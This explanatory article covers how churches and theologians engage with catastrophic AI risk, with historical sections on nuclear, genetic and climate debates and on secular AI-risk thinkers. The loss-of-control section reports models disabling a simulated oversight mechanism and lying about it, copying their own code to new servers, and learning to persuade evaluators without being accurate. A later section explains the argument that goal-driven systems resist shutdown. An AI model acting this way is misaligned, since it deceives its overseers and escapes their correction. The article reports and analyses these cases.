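# Faith communities, theology and catastrophic risk from AI

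## What catastrophic AI risk is and who the faith communities are

In September 2025 the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met at the Vatican with Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan friar who had advised Pope Francis on artificial intelligence (AI), and a dozen other people to draft an appeal to Pope Leo XIV. One of the drafters recalled in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025) that they argued over the meaning of "superintelligence". The appeal called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public had consented.

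Bengio and Russell are among the scientists who warn that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Since about 2019, and especially since 2023, churches, other religious bodies and individual theologians have taken up the warning, often alongside scientists and campaigners who do not share their faith. Other believers doubt or reject it. *Perspectives of Traditional Religions on Positive AI Futures*, from the Future of Life Institute, estimates that about 84 per cent of the world's population holds to a traditional religion. The institute has a stake in the matter because it campaigns against the race to build ever more powerful AI. Its president, the physicist Max Tegmark, also took part in the Rome meeting.

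### What counts as a catastrophe

Catastrophic AI risk is the chance that AI causes harm on the scale of a society or larger, through misuse, accident or loss of control. Risk here means the combination of a harm's probability and its severity, as defined in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations. A person can therefore think a catastrophe unlikely and still call it a serious risk.

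Existential risk is narrower. Riedener (2021), in *Existential risks from a Thomist Christian perspective*, adopts the philosopher Nick Bostrom's standard definition. A risk is existential, on this definition, if it could cause the "premature extinction" of intelligent life that began on Earth, or could ruin for good most of that life's chances of a "desirable" future. The word "premature" is needed because, as Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, humanity will die out eventually, if only through the heat death of the universe. The second half of the definition covers futures in which people survive. It includes a collapse of civilisation from which no later generation recovered, but not a world war fought with conventional weapons, provided that humanity could rebuild. The definition also involves a value judgement, because a Christian, a Buddhist and a secular philosopher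 may disagree about which futures are "desirable" even if all three would call extinction a disaster.

### The vocabulary of advanced AI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks. Bengio and colleagues use a slightly stricter definition, "all or almost all cognitive tasks", and the Vatican's *Antiqua et nova* (2025) uses a stricter one still, a single system that could perform any task within the scope of human intelligence. Superintelligence is AI that outperforms all humans at most intellectual tasks.

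Differences of this kind matter when somebody proposes a ban. *Fraternity in the age of AI*, the September appeal, refers to "agentic technologies with the potential to surpass human intelligence". "Agentic" here refers to AI agents, which are systems that pursue goals with little or no human oversight. A developer could arguably cross that line before any system had outperformed humans, because the wording requires only the potential to do so. Religious writers are not always careful with these distinctions. Wells, in *Is AI the end of the world?*, an article for the British Christian charity CARE, treats AGI and "Artificial Super-Intelligence" as two names for one thing. The legal study *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) states explicitly that a catastrophe would not require either, since less general systems could also cause one.

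Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what people intend or value. It is hard because developers train a model on data and reward some of its outputs rather than writing its goals in directly, and they cannot fully predict what it will learn. Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, but nobody could have distinguished this from learning to collect the coin until the coin was moved. In another experiment, the problem was the reward. Feedback on a system's answers made it better at convincing human evaluators that it was right, without making its answers more accurate.

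A further question is whether the intentions that count should be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society as a whole. A software company and a mosque network would probably answer differently.

### Three routes to catastrophe

The easiest risk to picture is misuse, where somebody uses AI to do deliberate harm, for instance to make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out, from tests before release, that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such a weapon.

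AI could cause a catastrophe through accident or conflict without anyone intending it. For example, a military might connect AI to its early-warning system, the software might mistake a sensor fault for a missile launch, and commanders with minutes to decide might believe it. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) reports that concern about AI and nuclear arms led an assembly of Nobel laureates to meet in the papal gardens at Castel Gandolfo in July 2026, and that the meeting ended with the signing of a declaration on the subject.

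Loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes. For example, a company might discover that an AI agent has been falsifying its reports, try to shut it down, and find that the agent has copied itself to computers the company cannot reach. Researchers have produced parts of this scenario in laboratories. Bengio and colleagues cite tests in which models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled a simulated oversight mechanism and then made false statements about it. In one study, researchers presented a model with code described as its own, and the model copied it to new servers.

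Bengio and colleagues write that the whole scenario requires three conditions at once: the system is able to undermine human control, it tends to use that ability, and people have deployed it where it has enough access to do harm. They also distinguish a passive loss of control, in which people rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control without any system acting to undermine it.

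Wells sorts the dangers in much the same way for Christian readers, under the names "manipulated", "misapplied" and "malevolent" AI. The last name is misleading, because loss of control does not require a machine to hate anyone or feel anything. Bengio and colleagues define the relevant capabilities only by a system's outputs and their effects, and assume nothing about consciousness. Being certain that machines have no soul therefore does not settle whether they could escape control.

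Experts disagree about how likely this is. Some consider human extinction plausible. Others do not, because they think either that AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. In February 2026 Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but not at a level that would enable loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, published that August, repeats their judgement rather than independently confirming it, but adds a warning that early signs point to highly autonomous, goal-directed systems as an imminent concern.

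### Who speaks for a faith community

A faith community is an organised body of believers, such as a church, a denomination, a mosque network or an interfaith council. These bodies differ in who may speak for them. The pope can teach all Catholics, while many Protestant denominations speak through assemblies of delegates. Sunni Islam has no equivalent of the pope. A qualified scholar may issue a fatwa, an opinion on a point of religious law, and its weight depends on the scholar's standing and on who recognises it. Shaykh Abdallah Bin Bayyah, whom the Holy See Press Office (2024) quoted in support of joint work on the ethics of AI, chairs the fatwa council of the United Arab Emirates, which gives him an official voice there but no formal authority over a Muslim in Indonesia. Jewish movements have rabbinic bodies that guide their own members. Hindus and Buddhists follow many separate teachers,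 orders and temples, and no one has authority over them all. Headlines about "the Muslim view" or "the Hindu view" of AI therefore nearly always describe the views of only some Muslims or Hindus.

The kind of document matters as much as the speaker.

An encyclical is a formal letter of papal teaching, among the weightiest documents a pope issues. Leo XIV released his first, *Magnifica humanitas*, on 25 May 2026. ChinaTalk's *Render Unto Caesar, Not Unto Claude* (2026) reports that the encyclical is about protecting the human person in the time of AI. In the Irish Examiner's *The story of Pope Leo's 'landmark' text on AI technology*, a member of the encyclical's launch panel places it in a line of papal social teaching that goes back to Leo XIII's 1891 letter on the industrial revolution and working people. Catholics owe such teaching a real assent of mind and will, although popes do not normally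 use encyclicals to define doctrine infallibly. The strength of that assent varies with the kind of claim. The principle that each person has God-given dignity binds a Catholic firmly, while a pope's reading of a technical forecast, or his preference for one treaty design over another, deserves respect but leaves room for informed disagreement.

A doctrinal note ranks below an encyclical because it comes from a Vatican department rather than the pope himself. The departments for doctrine and for culture and education issued the note *Antiqua et nova* in January 2025, and Pope Francis approved the text and ordered its publication. It is official teaching, so Catholics cannot dismiss it as one cardinal's opinion, but a later pope can develop or revise its judgements more easily than those of an encyclical.

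A denominational resolution gets its authority from a majority vote of delegates to a church's assembly, who debate the text first. It is therefore fair evidence of what the church's active members were willing to endorse that year. Whether it is binding depends on the church's constitution. In the Southern Baptist Convention, the largest Protestant denomination in the United States, every congregation governs itself, so a resolution records the opinion of the delegates at one meeting and no local church has to act on it.

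An open letter commits only the people who sign it. The evangelical leader Johnnie Moore and others put their names and reputations behind a letter on AI to President Trump in 2025, but evangelicals at large had no say in its wording. The September appeal is also an open letter of this kind, despite where its drafters wrote it. They described themselves as "an independent roundtable" of people from many nations and faiths, and they addressed the appeal to the pope. The Holy See Press Office's *Audience with participants in the "World Meeting on Human Fraternity"* (2025) names St Peter's Basilica and three other bodies as organisers of the larger gathering, so the Church did host it, but Leo did not adopt the appeal by receiving it. According to Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025), his themes when he met the participants that week were war, migrants, poverty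 and loneliness.

Some statements fall between a resolution and an open letter. In November 2024, leaders from the Christian Council of Nigeria and the Muslim body Jama'atu Nasril Islam met in Abuja and issued a joint communiqué on AI. They came as representatives, which gives the communiqué more weight than a set of private signatures, but no assembly of ordinary Nigerian Christians or Muslims had voted on it. The Future of Life Institute co-organised the meeting and supported a consultation of 25 African bishops and archbishops the following July. Judging how far such events reflect a religious community's own priorities requires knowing who proposed the topic and who paid.

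Theologians and philosophers who publish articles speak only for themselves. Riedener, a philosopher at the University of Zurich, says at the start of his article that there is no single Christian moral doctrine, and he begins from the thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas because Aquinas's work is elaborate and influential. An article like his can show what follows from premises that many Christians hold, but it isn't evidence that any church has accepted the conclusion.

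The same goes for an adviser's opinion piece, although readers more easily mistake these for official statements. In *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence*, published in December 2025, Benanti argued that nobody should develop superintelligence without scientific consensus and public consent. The editors had marked the piece as opinion, though its title suggests an official Church position. Wiaterek, in *Vatican Request for Information on the State of AI*, called it "an insider's view" and said that people in AI safety were still waiting for an official Holy See document.

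### The questions at issue

This engagement raises three questions. One is why churches and scientists took up this danger, and why they did so together. Churches already had plenty to say about AI and jobs, surveillance or weapons, and scientists do not usually bring their forecasts to a pope. Wiaterek offers part of an answer from the secular side, arguing that papal approval carries moral capital, which campaigners could use as bargaining power with governments. That is a reason to seek an alliance, but it is not evidence that the danger is real.

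Faith communities also have to decide whose warnings to believe. Very few bishops or imams can check a claim about how an AI model behaves in training, so they have to rely on expert testimony. But the experts disagree, and many of them are not religious. An atheist engineer has the same difficulty deciding whether to believe a theologian's warning about human pride.

The remaining question is on what grounds theology can speak in public about technology. Engineers know the machines better, and many of the citizens who would live under a resulting law do not accept the Bible, the Qur'an or the authority of a pope.

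## How religious bodies came to judge dangerous technology in public, 1945–2016

The atomic bomb forced churches to face that last question long before AI did. In 1946 a group of Protestant theologians working for the Federal Council of Churches, then the main alliance of Protestant denominations in the United States, called the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki "morally indefensible". In 1954 Pope Pius XII condemned nuclear warfare that "entirely escapes the control of man". Neither judgement required much technical knowledge. It was harder to judge whether a government could rightly keep such weapons or threaten to use them, and the Catholic bishops who tried had to decide whose account of the facts to trust.

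### Nuclear weapons

The world's Catholic bishops met in Rome between 1962 and 1965 for the Second Vatican Council. In December 1965 they issued *Gaudium et spes*, on the Church in the modern world (Holy See, 1965). In it they denied that the Church was tied to any political system, but claimed the freedom "to pass moral judgment" on public matters when a person's fundamental rights or the salvation of souls required it.

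The bishops used that freedom to judge war. They held that governments could defend their people, but that any act of war aimed indiscriminately at destroying whole cities was "a crime against God and man himself". This judgment rests on the principle that soldiers may not deliberately kill civilians, which is centuries older than the bomb. The bishops saw a new hazard in owning weapons that could destroy cities, because it gave people an occasion to commit these crimes and could draw them through a chain of events into atrocious decisions.

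On deterrence, the policy of preventing an attack by threatening unbearable retaliation, the council held back. The bishops noted that many people thought it the most effective way to keep some sort of peace, and left open whether those people were right. They did judge the arms race, which they called "an utterly treacherous trap for humanity" because it aggravated the causes of war and used up money that the poor needed. They wanted disarmament at an equal pace on all sides, with workable safeguards. (Leo XIV would apply the word "disarm" to AI in 2026.)

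The American bishops could not leave the question of deterrence open so easily, since their own government had one of the two largest nuclear arsenals. After their general meeting in November 1980, they set up a committee to write a pastoral letter, a teaching letter from bishops to their people. The committee heard two former defence secretaries, Harold Brown and James Schlesinger, along with arms-control specialists, theologians and Gene Sharp, a theorist of nonviolent resistance. It also met the serving defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger. Its main consultant was Bruce Russett, a political scientist at Yale. The committee sent the bishops two drafts in 1982, and in January 1983 American representatives discussed the project with European bishops at the Vatican. The conference adopted the third draft by 238 votes to 9, according to Christianity Today's *Catholic Bishops Say "No" to Nuclear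 Arms*.

At the start of *The Challenge of Peace* (1983), the National Conference of Catholic Bishops warned that its statements did not all have the same authority. Some were moral principles that bind everyone, such as civilian immunity and proportionality (the harm a military act does must not outweigh the good it can achieve). Some repeated the teaching of popes and the Second Vatican Council. Others applied the principles to particular cases, and so depended on circumstances that could change or that people of good will could interpret differently. The bishops called these applications "not binding in conscience", but said Catholics owed them serious attention.

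Their example of an application was "no first use", a promise never to be the first side to use nuclear weapons. NATO had refused to make it, because it wanted the option of a nuclear reply if Soviet tanks were overrunning Western Europe. To apply the principle of proportionality, the bishops needed to know whether a small nuclear strike would stay small. Expert witnesses told them that commanders in battle probably could not keep strict control, and that the strikes would multiply and spread beyond military targets. Former officials had said much the same in print, including Brown, who had written while in office that the odds of losing control were high. The bishops concluded that nobody could justify starting a nuclear war on any scale, but added in a note that this conclusion did not have "the same force as the principles themselves". A Catholic who accepted proportionality but doubted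 the experts' forecast could therefore reject "no first use" without rejecting Church teaching.

Experts disagreed more sharply about whether two sides already exchanging nuclear strikes could keep the exchange limited. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops declined to settle the technical debate. It asked six questions, including whether leaders would know what was happening and what assurance there was against computer errors in the middle of a nuclear war, given the accidents already known from peacetime. Until someone answered satisfactorily, the bishops wrote, the burden of proof lay with those who said that limits would hold. This rule is sensible when a mistake could kill millions and nobody can test the claim by experiment. But deciding who has to prove what is a moral decision, and strategists have no special authority to make it.

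The bishops gave deterrence itself a "strictly conditional" acceptance, as a step towards disarmament and never as a permanent basis for peace. Ronald Reagan's national security adviser had assured them in writing that the United States did not target Soviet civilians "as such". But the bishops also quoted a study by the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, the Vatican's scientific advisory body, which found that military sites are so widely scattered that even an attack limited to them would devastate a whole country.

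Some Catholics thought that bishops should not be doing this. In Crisis Magazine's *The Apostolic Mission of Catholic Bishops in the Political Order*, a critic of the draft complained that it mixed Catholic principles with partisan proposals and judgements of fact, such as its endorsement of a freeze on nuclear weapons by both superpowers. The final letter meets much of this complaint by sorting its claims. The bishops also explained that they had chosen their own wording for a halt to new weapons so that no political campaign could claim their support. But they still recommended the halt, and newspaper readers would hear about the recommendation and probably not the explanation. The bishops knew of this danger, since they quoted the council's warning that people easily confuse a political solution with the Gospel.

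### Genetic engineering

Scientists were the first to raise the alarm about genetic engineering. In the early 1970s they learned to splice DNA from one species into another, and some worried that a laboratory bacterium carrying a cancer gene might escape and spread. In 1974, leading molecular biologists asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments. The following February, 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California and proposed safety rules under which most of the work could resume. Within a few years, with no injuries reported, regulators were relaxing those rules.

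Religious leaders entered the debate in June 1980, days after the Supreme Court allowed an inventor to patent a living microorganism. The general secretaries of the National Council of Churches (Claire Randall), the Synagogue Council of America (Rabbi Bernard Mandelbaum) and the United States Catholic Conference (Bishop Thomas Kelly) sent a joint letter to President Jimmy Carter, reprinted in the President's Commission's *Splicing Life* (1982). They warned of "a new era of fundamental danger" and wrote that "those who would play God will be tempted as never before". They asked who would control the new organisms, who would benefit, and whether profit should decide. They also argued that mistakes might be irreversible, because governments could ban a harmful chemical, as they had banned the pesticide DDT, but an organism that reproduces might be impossible to recall.

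Their request was modest by comparison. They claimed that no government agency was dealing adequately with the ethical questions. They wanted people from across society to consider those questions and advise the government, but they did not ask for a ban.

The President's Commission, a federal body on medical ethics, already existed when the religious leaders complained, though The Christian Science Monitor's *Gene splicing* (January 1983) reports that Carter created it in response. The commission studied genetic engineering at the request of Carter's science adviser, although the study was not part of its legal mandate. Its staff surveyed the government and found at least 15 agencies with present or potential involvement in genetic engineering, but none responsible for examining the field as a whole. The commissioners therefore agreed that the religious leaders' complaint about oversight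 was "well founded".

They were less persuaded by the charge of "playing God". At their request, the three organisations appointed scholars to explain its theological basis. None of those scholars thought that gene splicing was wrong in itself. They explained that the Bible makes human beings in some sense co-creators with God, and that people have a duty to use their powers for human benefit but can also misuse them. Pope John Paul II took a similar view in October 1982, when he approved of gene splicing to treat chromosomal diseases but condemned experiments on human embryos.

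The commissioners then considered what else the phrase might mean. If it meant interfering with nature, an optician who prescribes glasses does that too. If it meant crossing the barriers between species, farmers had long bred mules from horses and donkeys. The commissioners worried more about partly human hybrids, which someone might want to create as slaves, but did not expect this to become possible in the foreseeable future. The remaining meaning was a warning that people were acquiring "God-like powers" without the knowledge to foresee the consequences of using them. On this reading, gene splicing is risky rather than wrong in itself, and the right response is careful oversight. The commissioners suggested several forms of oversight, including a standing body of 11 to 15 members, most of them non-scientists.

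The letter succeeded where it made a claim that somebody could check, but its alarm was less effective. The President's Commission thought fears of a Frankenstein's monster were exaggerated, and it reported that regulators now presumed most experiments safe and expected opponents to prove otherwise. Six months later, the Catholic bishops placed the burden of proof on those who thought a nuclear war could be kept limited. The two positions are compatible because biologists had worked with spliced organisms for years and had no injuries to report, whereas nobody had experience of keeping a nuclear war small.

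Some believers, however, objected to altering human genes whatever the consequences, and a warning about ignorance did not express that objection. Hilts (1983), in *Clergymen Ask Ban on Efforts To Alter Genes*, reported that in June 1983 a large group of religious leaders asked scientists never to attempt to alter human heredity, because once the process began there was "no logical place to stop". The signatories ranged from the television evangelist Jerry Falwell to the presiding bishop of the Episcopal Church, and included 22 Catholic bishops by Hilts's count, or 23 according to Time's *Clergymen warn about the implications of genetic engineering*. Jeremy Rifkin, a secular campaigner against biotechnology, had organised the appeal. A slippery slope is a weak reason for a permanent ban, since it assumes that no later law could draw a line. The ban would also have ruled out heritable treatments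 for disease, which the scholars who advised the commission had not condemned outright.

The Protestant side later produced a more considered statement. The National Council of Churches (1986) adopted a policy on genetics that started from the sacred worth of human life, the reality of disease and sin, and the human duty to care for creation. Its drafters expected to revise it within several years. They also acknowledged that a well-received statement would benefit the council's reputation.

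### Climate change and the technocratic paradigm

Pope Francis published *Laudato si'*, the first encyclical devoted to the environment, on 18 June 2015 and addressed it to every person on the planet. He accepted the scientific consensus that human activity causes most of the recent warming, and wrote that the Church does not presume to settle scientific questions. He argued that people have an obligation, as a matter of justice, to prevent climate change because those least responsible for it will suffer most from it.

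Francis also explained how humanity had got into this position. He blamed what he called the technocratic paradigm, in which efficiency, control and profit alone decide. In a workshop, an engineer can harmlessly treat a material as something to measure and master, but Francis saw harm in bringing the same habit to economics and politics. People then count a forest as tonnes of timber and a worker as a cost, without asking what either is for. When damage appears, they look for another technical fix and leave the aims that caused the damage in place. Francis praised what technology had done for medicine and engineering, but he listed nuclear energy, biotechnology and information technology among the powers that give people with knowledge and money dominance over everyone else.

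Much of this came from Romano Guardini, a German priest and philosopher of Italian birth, whose book *The End of the Modern World* appeared in 1950. The future Pope Francis began a doctorate on Guardini in the 1980s but never finished it. Guardini argued that modern people wrongly assume that any increase in power is progress. He thought their power had grown much faster than the conscience and self-discipline needed to use it well, and that they stopped noticing how far technology shaped their lives because they took its products for granted. Francis quoted him on all these points. His main addition was to give far more attention to who profits from technology and what happens to the poor.

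The technocratic paradigm is persuasive as a description of a common way of thinking, but less useful for deciding whether a particular technology is dangerous. The same concern for efficiency and profit can lead people to build a coal plant or a solar farm, though the coal plant warms the planet far more. Working out which technologies to restrict still requires engineers and climate scientists.

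### Did the encyclical change minds?

American opinion on climate change already followed party lines. Before the encyclical, 62 per cent of Catholic Democrats but only 24 per cent of Catholic Republicans believed that human activity was changing the climate. To find out whether a pope could shift such views, Li, Hilgard and colleagues (2016), in *Cross-pressuring conservative Catholics?*, interviewed 2,755 American adults by telephone, 1,381 in the week before the encyclical's publication and 1,374 in the two weeks after it. The total included 711 additional Catholics, recruited to make the figures for that group more reliable.

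The main analysis pooled both survey waves and compared people who had heard of the encyclical with people who had not, rather than comparing responses before and after publication. Only 29 per cent of those interviewed after publication had heard of it. Overall, awareness made almost no difference to how far people accepted climate change and worried about it. But the political gap was wider among people who knew of the encyclical. Liberals in this group were more concerned than other liberals, and conservatives were less concerned than other conservatives. The pattern was much the same for Catholics and non-Catholics.

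Conservative Catholics had to choose between their pope and their political allies. Those who had heard of the encyclical rated Francis as less credible on climate than those who had not, while liberal Catholics who had heard of it rated him as more credible than those who had not. Li and colleagues had asked about his credibility on "moral obligations to address climate change", so the conservatives' doubts about him extended beyond science to morality, where he might have expected most deference.

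In the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release about the study, *Pope's Encyclical Did Not Raise Broad Public Concern Over Climate Change*, Li said that the message had "backfired" with conservatives. The data support a weaker claim, because the differences were small and people who already had strong views may have been more likely to notice the encyclical. To test this, the researchers examined 602 people whom they had interviewed before and after its publication. The 175 who had learned of the encyclical between interviews did not become significantly more divided about climate change. People did again adjust their view of the pope's credibility to fit their politics, though conservative Catholics seemed less willing than other conservatives to rate him as less credible. Response rates were also low, at about 7 per cent for most of the telephone sample.

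A later analysis of panel data from the same research centre, summarised by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2017), also concluded that people accepted or rejected the message according to how credible they found Francis. An experiment from May 2016 had a more encouraging result. According to Pacific Standard's *The Lasting Effects of Pope Francis' Climate Change Edict*, Jonathon Schuldt of Cornell University and his colleagues surveyed 1,212 American adults online and showed half of them a photograph of the pope before asking about climate. Those who saw it were more likely to see climate change as a moral issue, and the effect was particularly strong among Republicans. An immediate reaction to a photograph may not last, and people can come to see an issue as moral without changing their minds about the facts. Still, because the experiment assigned people to groups at random, it is better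 evidence of cause and effect than a comparison between people who had and had not heard of an encyclical.

Many Catholics barely encountered the message. Li and colleagues cite a July 2015 poll in which 40 per cent of American Catholics knew of the encyclical, and only 23 per cent of those, or about one American Catholic in eleven, had heard about it at Mass. A church that wants to influence opinion on a technical danger apparently cannot rely on its own services to spread the message.

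### Should churches speak about technology at all?

Two Catholic politicians had already objected to Francis's involvement. Jeb Bush, then running for president, questioned the Church's place in politics, saying that he did not get his economic policy from his pope. Rick Santorum, a former senator, doubted the Church's competence and thought it would do better "leaving science to scientists".

The bishops, the general secretaries and Francis all relied on roughly this reply. Technology changes what people can do to one another, and which of those things they may do is a moral question. Religious traditions have thought about morality for a very long time and have something to say about it, so they may and should speak about technology.

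The weakest step in the argument is the claim that religious traditions have something to contribute, because their moral views may add nothing to secular ones. The President's Commission found that religious and secular critics of genetic engineering had "essentially the same concerns". But the secular critics had been publishing for years, and the commission began its study only when three religious leaders wrote to the president. A religious body can add force to an argument, and sometimes bring it an audience, even when the content is not new.

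The conclusion also claims both that churches may speak and that they should. Everyone may speak, but whether churches should depends on their getting the facts right, and Santorum had a point about that. The American bishops' method is the best answer to him, since a church without such a method is asking people to trust it on a subject it has not studied. The bishops heard witnesses on both sides, said which of their conclusions depended on a forecast, and told Catholics that they could disagree with those.

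Bush's objection is harder to answer, because the argument does not show that a government may base a law on what a church says. Laws bind people of every religion and none. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the American philosopher John Rawls argued that free and equal citizens will always disagree about religion and the meaning of life, and that it is disrespectful to coerce people for reasons they could not reasonably be expected to accept. He concluded that on basic questions of justice, lawmakers should rely on public reason, his term for considerations that all citizens could accept whatever their religion.

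Rawls applied this rule mainly to judges, officials and candidates, and to citizens when they vote on fundamental matters. Churches belong to what he called the background culture, where people may argue however they like. In a 1997 essay he relaxed the rule to let anyone bring religious arguments into political debate at any time, as long as somebody in due course offers public reasons sufficient to support the same conclusion. This condition is known as the proviso.

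*The Challenge of Peace* comes close to meeting Rawls's proviso. The National Conference of Catholic Bishops wrote for both Catholics and the wider public, and claimed that both are "equally bound by certain key moral principles" because God has written a law on every human heart. An atheist will not accept that explanation but may well accept the principle that armies must not massacre civilians, which is enough for Rawls. *Laudato si'* is a mixed case because it combines an argument about harm to the poor, which needs no theology, with the teaching that the earth is a gift from God.

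The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas thought that Rawls still asked too much of ordinary believers. In *Religion in the Public Sphere* (2006) he argued that citizens should be free to speak in purely religious terms, even if they can find no secular ones. He thought translation into secular language was necessary only in parliaments, courts and ministries. He also wanted secular citizens to help with the translation by listening for what might be true in religious speech. He had warned in 2001 that translation can lose something, as when people replaced the idea of sin with guilt under human law. Chu's *God is Green* draws on Habermas to ask what the Catholic Church could contribute to international climate debate, which Chu thinks has focused too narrowly on secular participants.

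Nicholas Wolterstorff, an American Protestant philosopher, rejected such limits. In *Religion in the Public Square*, a debate with Robert Audi published in 1997, he wrote that many religious people believe they *ought* to base their decisions about justice on their faith, so telling them to set it aside in politics means telling them to live in a way they think is wrong. Defenders of Rawls answer that his rule treats everybody alike, since a utilitarian may not impose utilitarianism on others either. Wolterstorff replied that the rule works unevenly in practice, because people notice when a senator quotes Isaiah but usually regard a senator who relies on a secular philosophy as neutral.

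Wolterstorff seems right about speech. When believers hide their actual reasons, the debate is less honest and their opponents cannot answer those reasons. But laws are different, because people who disagree with them still have to obey. A legislator who can tell an atheist only that God forbids something has given the atheist no reason to accept the law, and would hardly accept the same treatment from a legislator of another faith. Habermas puts the line in about the right place, although believers who hold public office still bear the burden Wolterstorff described.

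### A translation worked through

One religious argument is that people bear the image of God, so no machine may decide to kill. For Jews and Christians, bearing the image of God means that every person has a God-given dignity, whatever their abilities. A secular version might run as follows. Every person has equal worth, regardless of ability or usefulness. Anyone who decides to kill a person should therefore be able to grasp what that death means, see a reason for mercy, and answer for the decision afterwards. Machines cannot do these things, so no machine may decide to kill.

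The secular version keeps much of the religious argument. It leads to the same conclusion and protects the same people, including those too young, old or ill to be useful to anyone. It is also easier to turn into law, because a treaty can require a named human commander to approve each attack.

The secular version loses the explanation of why people have this worth. Believers hold that God gives it, so no government can take it away. A secular philosopher can say that human worth is simply basic, or can follow Immanuel Kant and base it on the capacity to reason. Kant's answer has trouble with newborn babies, who cannot yet reason, and with future machines, which perhaps could. The secular version also loses the idea that killing is an offence against God as well as the victim.

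The secular version is also more vulnerable to new evidence, because it depends on what machines cannot do, and their abilities change. Suppose an autonomous weapon killed half as many civilians by mistake as human soldiers did. Someone who judges actions only by their results would want armies to use it, and defenders of the secular argument would have to explain why accountability matters more than the lives it would save.

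The religious version has a gap of its own, although it can seem absolute. Most Christians who believe in the image of God have also believed that a human soldier may sometimes kill, so the doctrine alone does not rule out killing. Genesis 9 even gives it as the reason for putting murderers to death. To get from the image of God to a ban on machines that kill, a believer has to add that only a being who can recognise that image, and answer to God for destroying it, may decide to kill. This is very close to the step about understanding and accountability in the secular version. The translation loses the believer's deepest reason, but that reason was never enough by itself. A bishop who wants the ban to apply even to a more accurate machine has to argue for this added step, as an atheist would.

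## Secular thinkers who warned of AI catastrophe, and the charge that their fear is a religion

Scientists have also expressed technical worries in religious language. The mathematician Norbert Wiener did this in *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), whose title refers to the clay servant of Jewish legend. Wiener had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, and he knew of an IBM program that got better at checkers by playing it. He asked what would happen when people gave machines that learn more serious work.

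Wiener took his main example from "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by W. W. Jacobs. A couple wish on a magic talisman for £200. A man from the factory where their son works then tells them that their son has been killed in an accident, and offers them £200 in sympathy. Magic in such stories grants exactly what people ask for, whatever they meant, and Wiener expected learning machines to be just as "literal-minded". If an army programmed one to win a war game, it would pursue victory even if that meant exterminating its own side, unless the programmers had included survival in the definition of victory. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were already toying with the idea of letting such machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons.

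People usually notice partway through a task that they are getting the wrong thing, and turn back. Wiener thought they would lose this chance with a machine that nobody could inspect until it had finished. He also thought fail-safe devices were not enough, because engineers can design them only for dangers they have recognised, and people might not recognise a threat of human extermination until they were already facing it.

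Wiener borrowed the religious terms "sorcery" and "simony" (the sale of holy things) to describe using automation for selfish profit or nuclear war, but he said the wrong was the same whether or not one believed in God.

A year later the British statistician I. J. Good added a reason to expect machines far more capable than people. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so this machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Vinge quotes this condition in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993).

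The argument has a gap, because each improvement might be harder to find than the last, which would slow the process down. Yudkowsky, who later built on Good's work, called the likely speed an open problem.

In the same 1965 paper, Good wrote that human survival depended on building the machine early. By 1998 he suspected that "survival" should be replaced with "extinction", according to James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013). Gizmodo reports that he gave the existence of God a small positive probability so that he could learn from any new evidence.

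### From Good's machine to the modern argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American theorist, wrote in 2000 that the "singularity", the moment when AI overtakes human intelligence, was a good thing that people should help bring about. He then came to believe that it would kill everyone unless somebody first worked out how to control it, and the research institute he had founded, now based in Berkeley, took up that problem. In 2025 he and the institute's president, Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The Swedish philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, set out the subject in academic terms, defining existential risk in 2002 and publishing *Superintelligence* in 2014.

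Their argument assumes that a sufficiently capable system will choose actions by how well they serve some goal. Suppose the goal is to prove as many theorems as possible. The system could prove more theorems with more computers, and none if someone switched it off. It therefore has reason to gather computers and prevent a shutdown, although nobody gave it a wish for power or a fear of death. The same holds for a great many other goals, a pattern Bostrom calls instrumental convergence.

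An AI could harm people simply because they are in its way. Christ and Pop Culture's *Will Humanity Face Extinction?* quotes Daniel Dewey, a colleague of Bostrom's, who imagined an AI tearing apart the Earth to build solar panels and giving no more thought to humans than builders give to an ant colony.

The danger would disappear if developers could give a system exactly the right goal, but they can't yet do this reliably. Wiener worried about people who state their wishes badly, but developers of modern AI can state a wish well and still train in a different goal, as happened with the agent and the coin. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a mature AI's preferences will be "practically impossible to predict" and almost certainly at odds with human ones. They add that engineers will get only one try. People can correct a system while it is weak, but their method of aligning it must already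 work by the time it is strong enough to resist correction.

The argument is weakest where it moves from "most goals" to the goals that trained systems will actually have. Most possible goals may well be dangerous in a very powerful system, but developers do not pick goals at random. They train systems on human writing and reward answers that people like. Experiments are needed to find out whether this produces systems that are safe or ones that only look safe.

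### Moral motives

One motive requires no special philosophy, since a catastrophe could kill the roughly eight billion people alive today. Ozy Brennan, a writer in Yudkowsky's circle, calls him "one of the most profoundly anti-death people I have ever met" in Religion News Service's *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?* (2026).

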